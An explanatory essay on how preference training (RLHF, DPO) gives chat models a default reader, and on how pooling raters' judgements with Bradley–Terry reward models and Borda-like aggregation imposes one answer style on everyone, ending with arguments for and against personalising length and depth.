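# The Typical User Assumed by Language Models, and the Personalisation of Response Style

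## How training gives a model a typical user

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. Every answer has a length and a depth. Depth here means how much prior knowledge the answer assumes and how far it goes into details, qualifications and reasons. Users can ask for a particular length or depth, or reveal something about themselves from which the model can infer one. Often they do neither. The model's typical user is the reader whose needs its answers fit in those cases.

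Suppose a schoolchild, a nurse and a statistician each open a new conversation and type "What is a p-value?" The child heard the term in a science video, the nurse is reading a report of a drug trial, and the statistician wants to check the wording of a definition before a lecture. The model can't tell from the question who is asking, so they all get the same answer, apart from some chance variation in phrasing. Say the answer is 250 words long. It defines a p-value as the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if there were no real effect. It also includes an example with a coin, the customary threshold of 0.05, and a warning that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

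A model's default answer is the one it gives when it has no instruction about style and no cue about the reader. If the default explanation of a p-value is 250 words long, somebody who took a statistics course years ago and has half forgotten it would find it about right. A child is lost by the end of the definition, and a nurse still does not know what "p = 0.03" means for patients. A statistician has to search the whole answer for one relevant sentence, which is less precise than a lecture requires. The default answer comes from training rather than from a developer writing it, and the stages of training show how it came to fit one reader better than others.

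### From predicting words to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a stretch of existing text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The text includes children's encyclopaedias, nursing textbooks and statistics journals, and after enough training the model can continue any of them. At this stage it has no single default reader. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the people who wrote the text as having "a wide variety of goals, priorities, and skillsets", and later training has to select among these.

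A model at this stage does not reliably answer questions either. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They showed GPT-3 a few lines of code and asked what the list C was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, A to D, as though the question came from an exam. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, explained what the list stores. That further training used a three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents these steps as the canonical pipeline, and adds that companies in practice repeat them many times with new preference data and new reward models.

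InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers trained GPT-3 to predict the tokens of answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. A contractor who writes an example answer to "What is a p-value?" has to choose its length and level of difficulty. The contractors' answers to real customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, perhaps 65 English words, and half had 39 tokens or fewer.

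Next, the fine-tuned model generated between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y).

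The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. In words: the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean fifty-fifty, and the wider the gap, the closer the chance comes to certainty. In symbols:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

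Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks A, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) over all pairs in which raters preferred A. Only gaps count, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes nothing, and scores can be compared only between answers to the same question.

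The formula for the score has variables for the prompt and the answer, but none for the person who asked or the person who judged. A plain answer about coins may suit the child and a formal one the statistician, but r has to score one higher or score them equal. Which one scores higher depends on how the judgements of many raters combine.

In the final step of the recipe, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards answers with higher scores. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what raters saw, so the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. The quantity they maximise is

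average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood after the example answers, KL is a measure of how far the two differ in the probabilities they assign, and β sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut through the last two steps, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which many developers now use. It rests on the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution:

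π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new model is the old one with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the score through the model itself: r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x). Nobody can practically compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only gaps between scores, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

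−log σ( β log[ π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ] − β log[ π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer A and lowers that of the rejected answer B, most strongly for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. The loss uses the same comparisons under the same assumptions, and it still has no variable that represents the reader.

The exact solution also shows roughly how much a slight preference among raters can affect the model's answers. If the model was equally likely to give either of two answers to the p-value question, and raters favour the one with the coin 52.5% of the time, the answers' scores differ by 0.1. With β set to 0.02, as in Ouyang and colleagues' work, the exact solution makes the favoured answer e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this solution, and a reward model's scores are noisy,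 but the calculation makes it less surprising that three people get the same answer instead of three draws from the wide range the model could produce before.

Recent pipelines keep this outline and add to it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, was trained on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Checking a sum doesn't depend on who is reading, so the model presumably learns its typical user from the example answers and the comparisons used in DPO.

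### Where a reader comes in

The assumption of a typical user starts with the training prompts. Half of the open questions in the InstructGPT comparison data were 18 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for clues about who is asking. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledge that contractors may have misread what users meant and could not see the setting a prompt came from. The users were also an unusual group of customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website, admitted for most of the project from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

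Newer collections draw more on everyday use. A common source is WildChat, a set of a million logged ChatGPT conversations. In the Olmo 3 recipe as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, WildChat supplies 302,406 of some 2.1 million example conversations, about one in seven. A set of reasoning problems with checkable answers supplies slightly more. Some questions are never rated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA gathered for training reward models, along with the guidelines for raters. Under those guidelines, raters set aside any prompt that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They would keep the nurse's question about p-values but set aside a follow-up about whether a patient should switch drugs.

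The instructions to InstructGPT's raters changed over time. Contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The published excerpt, which comes from the evaluations, describes helpful answers as ones that use clear language, address the question the user meant to ask, do not ramble, and do not take "football" to mean the American game. It does not specify to whom the language should be clear. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task, which in effect made the rater a stand-in for the user.

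A line in the instructions given to contractors can affect a model's default answers. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and they later noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and what the pumpkin is made of, before describing the pumpkin's destruction. They suspect that the instruction partly caused the hedging, but they ran no experiment to isolate its effect, and they call for more study of how different instructions change a model's behaviour.

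The HelpSteer3 guidelines are far more explicit about readers. Raters grade the language of each answer on a five-step scale. Children under six can follow an answer at the bottom step, people who have finished high school can probably follow the middle one, someone majoring in the subject at university can follow the fourth, and the top step requires the deep expertise that usually comes with postgraduate education. In most cases, this grade should affect which answer wins only if an answer is much simpler or more complex than the prompt suggests it should be. Wang and colleagues give two examples. In one, the prompt requests a PhD-level answer but the response covers only concepts a child would understand. In the other, the answer is so technical that "an average adult" would find it very hard to follow, though a much more accessible answer was possible.

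Under these rules, an answer to the p-value question written for the statistician loses marks for clarity, because the question sets no level and an accessible version exists. A simple answer isn't marked down for simplicity, since nobody asked for expertise, but it can lose marks for leaving out key information. The rules seem to favour an answer near the middle step, simple enough for a school leaver and complete enough to satisfy a checker. If two answers score equally, raters should slightly prefer the shorter. The rules also assume which languages the user knows. An English answer to a Chinese prompt loses only two points for clarity, while a Japanese answer loses four, because the user can reasonably be assumed to be fluent in English.

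OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, chosen partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 19 who filled in a survey, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, three quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. The most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists the narrow pool of raters and the almost entirely English data among the limits of the method. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those working on general English prompts were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

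Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that it matters little who the raters are. Contractors who had produced no training data and had taken no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had trained it. In a further test, reward models trained on four groups of raters correctly predicted 69.6% of a fifth group's choices, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. These results suggest that the models did not overfit to a handful of individuals, but they are weaker evidence about preferences for length and depth. All the contractors came through the same hiring firms, and the groups tested did not include schoolchildren or statisticians. The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was also coarse, since almost anyone would choose an answer over a list of exam options.

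Software now does some of the rating. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the comparisons used in Olmo 3's DPO stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser in 125,000 pairs from the output of 23 open models, and a heuristic rule decided another 125,000. Using a model as judge is cheap, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may carry the judge's biases into the new model. A judge trained on human comparisons also has its own typical user, which it may pass on.

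### Four people called "the typical user"

Ettinger and colleagues write that Olmo 3 Instruct "prioritizes typical user needs", and give avoiding excessive verbosity as their example. The "typical user" could be any of four people.

The typical user could mean the average rater. In the HelpSteer3 data, the p-value question would probably have gone to the science and mathematics pool, which required a relevant degree. So the average rater here is a science graduate, most likely American, who is paid to read the answer closely but does not need it. Three to five raters score each pair of answers, and Wang and colleagues average the three scores that lie closest together. They discard the pair if even those three differ widely. This process removes the score of a rater who wanted a different sort of answer from everyone else.

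An average of this kind need not describe anyone. In the classic demonstration, *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) checked how many of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel were approximately average on ten body measurements useful in clothing design. He counted men as average on a measurement if they were within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that covers the middle 25 to 30%. Of the whole group, 1,055 were average in height. Of those, 302 were also average around the chest, and 143 of these also had average sleeve length. Two men remained after nine measurements, and none after the tenth, even though body measurements are somewhat correlated. His figures imply that if the measurements were unrelated, about 82 men would have passed the first three tests instead of 143.

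Readers differ in what they know, what they want the answer for, how much time they have and how well they read English, so an answer pitched at the middle of each range may suit few of them. The parallel is limited because nobody has measured readers the way Daniels measured airmen, and because a reader can skim an answer that is too long but can't loosen a jacket that is too tight.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the ratings being averaged do not express a preference, because people asked for an opinion will produce one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure does not carry over to style, but the same problem may affect ratings of style, since a rater with no particular view on how long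 an explanation of p-values should be still has to pick one of two responses.

The phrase could also mean the intended reader described in the guidelines. In the HelpSteer3 guidelines that is the average adult who neither works in nor studies the subject. The science graduate doing the rating doesn't fit that description on the guidelines' own scale, and has to guess what the average adult would find hard. Sociologists of technology have studied imagined users of this sort for decades. In 1990 Steve Woolgar, who had watched a computer company try out a new machine on volunteers, argued that designers "configure the user", meaning that in building the machine they decide who its user is supposed to be and what that person may do with it. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams consider the paper a landmark but object to the research design it represents, which examines one moment in a technology's life.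 They want studies that follow a technology through a series of such moments. In *Reconfiguring the user*, Mackay, Carne and colleagues add that users do some of the configuring themselves, since they interpret what designers give them. Chat models leave unusual room for this, since a statistician who gets an answer written for the average adult can type "more formally, please" and have another in seconds.

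A third candidate is the most common actual user. This person can be identified only by counting users, and the result can change from one academic term to the next. For the p-value question, it might well be a university student with an exam coming up, who would want the definition in the form that earns marks. Logs such as WildChat bring real users' questions into training, but paid raters or models then decide which answers are good. A student's question about p-values can enter the data without any record of whether the student understood the reply.

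Finally, there is the reader whom the default answer happens to fit, who can be identified by working backwards from the answer. The 250 words about coins and thresholds suited somebody with a half-forgotten statistics course. This reader differs from the graduate doing the rating, the average adult in the guidelines and the student before an exam, and nobody need have intended the answer for them. The model had absorbed a great many textbooks, and was then trained on the preferences of graduates who followed rules written with the average adult in mind. The answer's fit to any particular reader is a by-product of that process.

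The four can coincide, and a developer who writes good guidelines, picks raters to match and studies its users will bring them closer together, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee this. "Typical user" is most useful as a name for the last of the four, because this is the reader who is served well without having to ask, and because researchers can test who that is by giving the default answer to people with different backgrounds. Using the term this way also distinguishes a fact about a model's answers from claims about its raters, guidelines or customers, each of which needs its own evidence.

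### Stereotypes and settings

A stereotype ascribes traits to a person based on a group they seem to belong to. It therefore needs a cue, such as a name, a dialect or a mention of a job. If a nurse writes "I'm a nurse" and the model leaves out mathematics it would otherwise have included, it may be applying a stereotype about nurses. The typical user is the reader the model assumed before the nurse mentioned the job.

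*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes, simple classifiers trained on synthetic conversations to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open chat model from Meta. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on conversations with planted cues, such as an outright statement of an attribute, were nearly perfect on other conversations built the same way, but failed to detect the beliefs about users that a model forms in natural conversation. So the way a model represents somebody who says "I am twelve" is a poor guide to what, if anything, it represents about somebody who just asks a question. A model's answers can fit a typical user without any such representation. For example, an answer can suit a former student who half remembers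 the subject simply because training made that answer probable.

Many chat products have a switch for shorter replies or place hidden style instructions before every conversation. People write these instructions and can read and change them quickly. Without such product settings, the model still has a default answer to "What is a p-value?", because the typical user comes from the model's weights, and changing it permanently takes more training.

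Developers publish rules about what default answers should look like and train models to follow them. The Olmo 3 team adjusted the length of the answers in its comparison data because it wanted brevity. Such choices become part of the model itself, so someone who runs Olmo 3 Instruct at home, with no product around it and no hidden instructions, still gets their effect.

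## Why pooled judgements produce one standard for everyone

A standard reward model has no variable for the reader, so three people who ask "What is a p-value?" get one answer. That would cost nothing if all three wanted the same explanation. The claim that pooling imposes one standard on people who want different ones therefore needs an argument:

1. People want different lengths and depths in answers to the same question.
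2. Training records do not identify the person who made each judgement.
3. Developers fit one reward to all the judgements together.
4. So everyone who types the same prompt gets an answer aimed at the same target.

The claim about records turns out to be false as it stands, though a small repair saves the argument.

### Do raters want different things?

Raters often disagree, but some of that disagreement could come from tiredness or carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes, using the individual judgements behind two datasets built largely from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them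 had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and tagged the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets, at 38% and 44%. Complexity, meaning how much expertise an answer assumes, came up in 10% of each sample. Errors in an answer, which one rater may catch and another miss, were tagged in 14% and 24%. In one verbosity case, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words on factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word explanation that it depends on the person.

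This is good evidence that people disagree about length, but weaker evidence that they disagree about depth. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and did not ask the raters. The counts also don't show that someone who preferred short answers would still prefer them a week later, so some of the disagreement may reflect moods rather than lasting tastes.

### What the reward model never receives

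For years, these splits were hardly visible in public data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier releases of both datasets gave only a combined judgement for each pair, and the HelpSteer2 release also left out pairs on which raters disagreed strongly.

Some training datasets identify the rater. PRISM, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*, links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their profiles. Companies that pay raters could presumably keep similar records.

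The argument requires only that the reward model doesn't receive the rater's identity. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. A developer may record the rater's name with every judgement, but the name is still hidden context if the reward model doesn't receive it. The term also covers a rater's mood and whether that day's instructions stressed helpfulness or harmlessness.

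In the basic case, each person contributes a single unlabelled comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that these judgements can't be sorted into groups of people with similar preferences, because nothing connects one judgement in favour of brevity with another.

### From a 62% majority to near-uniform behaviour

Fitting one reward to a divided pool need not hide the division, because the Bradley–Terry model can represent it as a small gap between two scores. Suppose raters compare a long and a short explanation of p-values. Sixty per cent of them like long answers and pick the long one with probability 0.9. The other 40% like short answers and pick the long one with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is

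0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

and the reward gap that reproduces it is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49.

Raters who like long answers have a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), about 2.20, and those who like short ones have a gap of about −1.39. No rater in this pool has the fitted gap of 0.49. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user, who in this case mildly prefers longer answers and chooses them 62% of the time.

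The mythical user doesn't match the average of the real users either. Its gap is smaller than their average gap, which is 0.76 when weighted by the size of the two camps. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) attributes the shortfall to the way choice rates level off as preferences get stronger. If the people who like long answers became 99% certain instead of 90%, their own gap would more than double, to 4.60, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.62 to 0.67. In a setting where the weights can be solved for exactly, each person's weight in the pooled reward depends on how variable their choices are, so people with firm preferences count least.

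In their simplest example, 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from the first of two options relative to the second, and the other 30% lose more. If they lose 4 units, the first option leaves people worse off by half a unit on average. Yet people choose it in about 52% of comparisons, because the majority who slightly prefer it is just large enough. The reward model therefore scores it higher.

A gap of 0.49 is modest, but the next stage of training amplifies it. If the drift penalty has weight β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.49 / 0.1), or about 130. A model that initially gave long and short answers equally often would then give the long one more than 99% of the time. The 40% of users who like short answers would almost never get one.

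*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, including the short one. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards a single output, and the penalty only opposes it.

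*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and shows that it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The result also depends on how often the starting model wrote long explanations. The same factor of 130 would raise their share to about 94% if it started at one in ten, but only to about 57% if it started at one in a hundred.

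Developers commonly train on the majority verdict of several raters, which can widen the gap before this stage begins. With five raters drawn at random from the pool above, the long answer wins the vote 72% of the time instead of 62%. The gap grows to 0.93, and the factor of 130 becomes roughly 10,000. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on their two datasets favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed, and training on every individual judgement did not fix this.

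An obvious remedy is to make the model's behaviour as mixed as the raters' opinions. In the example, setting β to 1 would do this exactly if the starting model gave long and short answers equally often. The trained model would then give 62% long answers and 38% short ones. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output, which is meant to produce this match whatever the starting model's habits. By their measure, a practical version brought the preferences of two small open models, once trained, 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's.

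Variety of this kind doesn't match answers to individual readers, because that would require some information about which length each reader prefers, and the model still has none. If it always gives the long answer, 60% of users get the length they like. If it mixes long and short answers at random in the raters' proportions, only 52% do, because many users who like long answers now get a short one.

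### When the compromise wins

With only two answers on offer, the larger camp gets its way. A third length changes the result. Suppose 40% of raters prefer short to medium and medium to long, and another 40% have exactly the reverse order. The remaining 20% put medium first and split evenly over which of the others comes next. The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. For every 100 raters, the points are:

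| Raters | Order of preference | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | short, medium, long | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 | long, medium, short | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | medium, short, long | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | medium, long, short | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | total | 90 | 120 | 90 |

Medium wins comfortably, although it gets only a fifth of the first choices. It also beats each rival 60 to 40 head to head, because everyone who favours the opposite extreme prefers medium to that rival.

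A reward model trained on these raters' comparisons would give short and long answers the same score and medium answers a score higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Those scores reproduce every pooled rate exactly, so a developer couldn't tell from the fit that four in five raters preferred a different length. The data would look the same if every rater slightly preferred medium answers and chose with a lot of noise. If the model started out equally likely to give each length and β were 0.1, after training it would give the medium answer about 97% of the time.

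The 250-word explanation of p-values could have come about this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the statistics of the loss, and not only because of explicit safety training.

### Why reward models count points

The reward model's agreement with the Borda count in this example follows from a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that it wins a comparison with another answer, which is the points system above on a different scale. They proved that when hidden context affects the judgements, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

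The core of the proof is short. At the best fit, nudging any one score up or down cannot improve the match to the data. Setting the relevant derivative to zero gives, for each answer a,

sum over b of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = sum over b of p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of pooled judgements that favour a over b. The left side is how often the model predicts that a will win, added up over all rivals, and the right side is how often it does win. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the answers with more actual wins must be the ones with higher scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists, and it leaves the order unchanged.

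The theorem assumes unlimited judgements, an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses that the equivalence holds only for unrestricted reward functions, whereas real reward models share their weights across millions of answers. So the Borda count is better understood as a tendency of this training than as a precise prediction for any one prompt.

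A Borda winner need not be what most people want. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours that also applies to length. Two people rank medium first, then short, then long. The other three rank long first, then medium, then short. Medium wins 7 pairwise comparisons, long 6 and short 2, so the fitted reward favours medium even though three of the five rank long first. Without the short option, long would have beaten medium three to two. The default therefore depends partly on which answers the raters happen to see, including answers that hardly anyone wants.

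Raters could also exploit the rule. If the three who like long answers falsely ranked medium last, long would win with 6 points, against 5 for short and 4 for medium. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive, but a paid rater who will never use the model has little reason to act on it.

In some pools, no set of scores can fit all the judgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a case in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Fitting each result would require a score gap of ln 2, but the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The paper also shows that a reward model whose representation distinguishes more answers encounters more of these cycles. Differences in length alone should rarely cause them, since somebody who likes short answers best will usually prefer medium to long. Cycles become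 more likely when answers also differ in formality, examples and layout.

Whether a Borda winner serves people well depends on how much they value their second choice, which comparisons of this kind don't measure. If the 100 raters value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.8 and their last at 0, giving everyone the medium answer yields an average value of 0.84, against 0.48 for the short one. If they value their second choice at only 0.1, the medium answer averages 0.28 and the short one 0.41. The medium answer wins the Borda count in both cases, because the raters' rankings are the same. The low value may be realistic for depth, since an explanation pitched halfway between a child and a statistician may be of little use to either.

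Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. They also found that the reward model does rank answers by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Length probably doesn't meet this condition well, since people are likely to differ more over very short and very long answers than over medium-length ones.

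The paper's example of harm is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US federal aid for low-income students, so pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a few seconds, but poorer students lose information that might decide whether they can afford to go. In terms of style, the dispute is about depth, and whether a general answer should include a detail that is unnecessary for most readers but essential for a few.

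### How much welfare a single standard can lose

Gölz and colleagues put bounds on the damage. They suppose that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and picks answer x over answer y with probability σ( k × (u(x) − u(y)) ). The number k measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. The distortion of a training method is then

best average utility that any single policy could achieve / average utility that the trained policy achieves

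in the worst case over possible populations. A policy here is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. A distortion of 1 means that the method found the best single policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it may deliver only half the available benefit.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

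even with unlimited people. The proof imagines a small minority that loves one answer and has no use for the rest, while the majority gets a little value from every answer except that one. Gölz and colleagues balance the sizes of the groups so that every comparison comes out at fifty-fifty. The minority's favourite has by far the highest average utility, but the data look like coin flips and contain no trace of it.

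For example, if someone choosing between their best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. It looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In this example, it guarantees users at least 43% of the best achievable average utility.

The guarantees for ordinary RLHF are weaker, and they also apply to DPO because the two are equivalent in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues showed that when there is no limit on how far training can move the model, the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 in the example. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this to twice the bound above, or about 4.7. For large k, it is impossible to prove a much lower maximum.

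Real training limits drift, and under such a limit the worst case grows exponentially with k. The example behind this result has three possible answers, A, B and C. Nearly everyone likes C best, gets a little value from A and gets none from B. A tiny minority loves only B. Most comparisons pit A or B against C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does because the minority prefers it so strongly. The fitted reward therefore puts B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift stops it from learning to, the trained model ends up giving B, which is useless to nearly everyone, instead of A.

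This requires a severe mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the model can give. Some mismatch is common, since the comparisons for Olmo 3 used output from 23 models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the starting model. All these figures are worst cases over every possible population. They show that the standard method offers no good guarantee, but they don't measure what users of any actual chatbot lose.

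The choice of benchmark matters more here than the exact bounds. Distortion compares a policy with the best *single* policy, so a method could score a perfect 1 and still give every reader the same answer. Aouad and colleagues propose a repair that captures average preferences more accurately but still applies them to everyone. It changes the loss so that only the winner of each comparison matters, not the margin. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, this ranks answers by average utility without any record of who judged. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

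In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider two equally common kinds of user and two answers, where each kind values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average value of one half. A policy that takes the kind of user into account can reach 1 by giving each user the answer they prefer. The paper also shows that knowing people's groups improves the worst-case guarantee only if group membership helps predict what people want.

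### The case for giving up the average

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training optimises for an "average user" who resembles no real person, and compares the result to making one size of shoe for all humans. For example, some people who ask for an explanation of a technical concept want a concise definition, while others want a detailed account with examples. Gârbacea regards these as legitimate differences rather than disagreements about quality.

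The paper makes two complaints about pooling. One is that the model learns only the majority's preference, so if 60% of raters prefer directness and 40% prefer careful caveats, it learns directness. The other is that averaged answers "partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one". The worked examples above show that both can happen, depending on which answers are available. With two lengths to choose from, the majority's choice wins, but with three, a compromise that few people rank first can win. The remedies differ because a minority that loses outright needs some way to get a different answer, while people who all receive a tolerable second choice may reasonably decide that getting a different one isn't worth the trouble.

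Gârbacea includes verbosity, format, tone and the level of expertise an answer assumes among the things that are clearly appropriate to personalise, because they mainly affect the person asking, but says factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. Much of the paper's evidence that pooling does harm concerns political opinions and cultural norms, and it doesn't follow that pooling does equal damage to the length and depth of answers.

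One reply is that people who want different answers rarely type identical prompts. A statistician may ask about "the p-value under a composite null", and a child may ask "what does p mean in science". Kirk and colleagues argue that because prompts loosely reflect users' preferences, a model fine-tuned on pooled judgements can learn different standards for different kinds of prompt without any information about the user.

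The earlier example shows how much this could help. Suppose half of all prompts use technical language, and 90% of the people who write them like long answers. The other half use plain language, and 30% of the people who write them like long answers. Overall, 60% still like long answers, but the pooled rate in favour of the long answer is now 0.83 for technical prompts and 0.41 for plain ones. Long answers therefore get the higher reward on technical prompts and short answers on plain ones, and the share of users who get the length they like rises from 60% to about 80%.

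This reply limits the argument without refuting it. The argument was about people who type the same prompt, and there is still one standard for each kind of prompt. One user in five still gets an answer of the wrong length, and most of these users like detail but write plainly. How often prompts sort people this well has to be measured. Kirk and colleagues found that training on individuals' own ratings was only slightly better than pooled training on the same diverse group, although the training data came from answers that models had been told to keep under 50 words.

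Others defend the shared default because it is predictable. If everyone gets the same answer to the same question, a teacher knows what a class has read, and an auditor can test a model once instead of once per user. Gârbacea replies that a model can vary its style within fixed bounds while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety. This answers the worry about accountability fairly well, since an auditor mostly cares whether the claims are right. But predictability also helps users, and the reply addresses that less well. Someone who has learned that a model tends to write 250 words knows when to add "in one sentence", and a model that keeps adjusting its style is harder to learn. This benefits people who know what to ask for, as the statistician probably does and the child may not.

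Most of the differences may also be too small to matter. Suppose 60% of raters pick the long answer with probability 0.55 and the other 40% with probability 0.45. Giving everyone the long answer then satisfies people in 51% of comparisons, and giving each group the length it prefers satisfies them in 55%. In the original example, where preferences are stronger, the same change raises the figure from 62% to 86%. Gârbacea responds to the claim that current models are good enough by arguing that satisfied users have never seen the alternative. That is true, but it doesn't show that the alternative would be much better.

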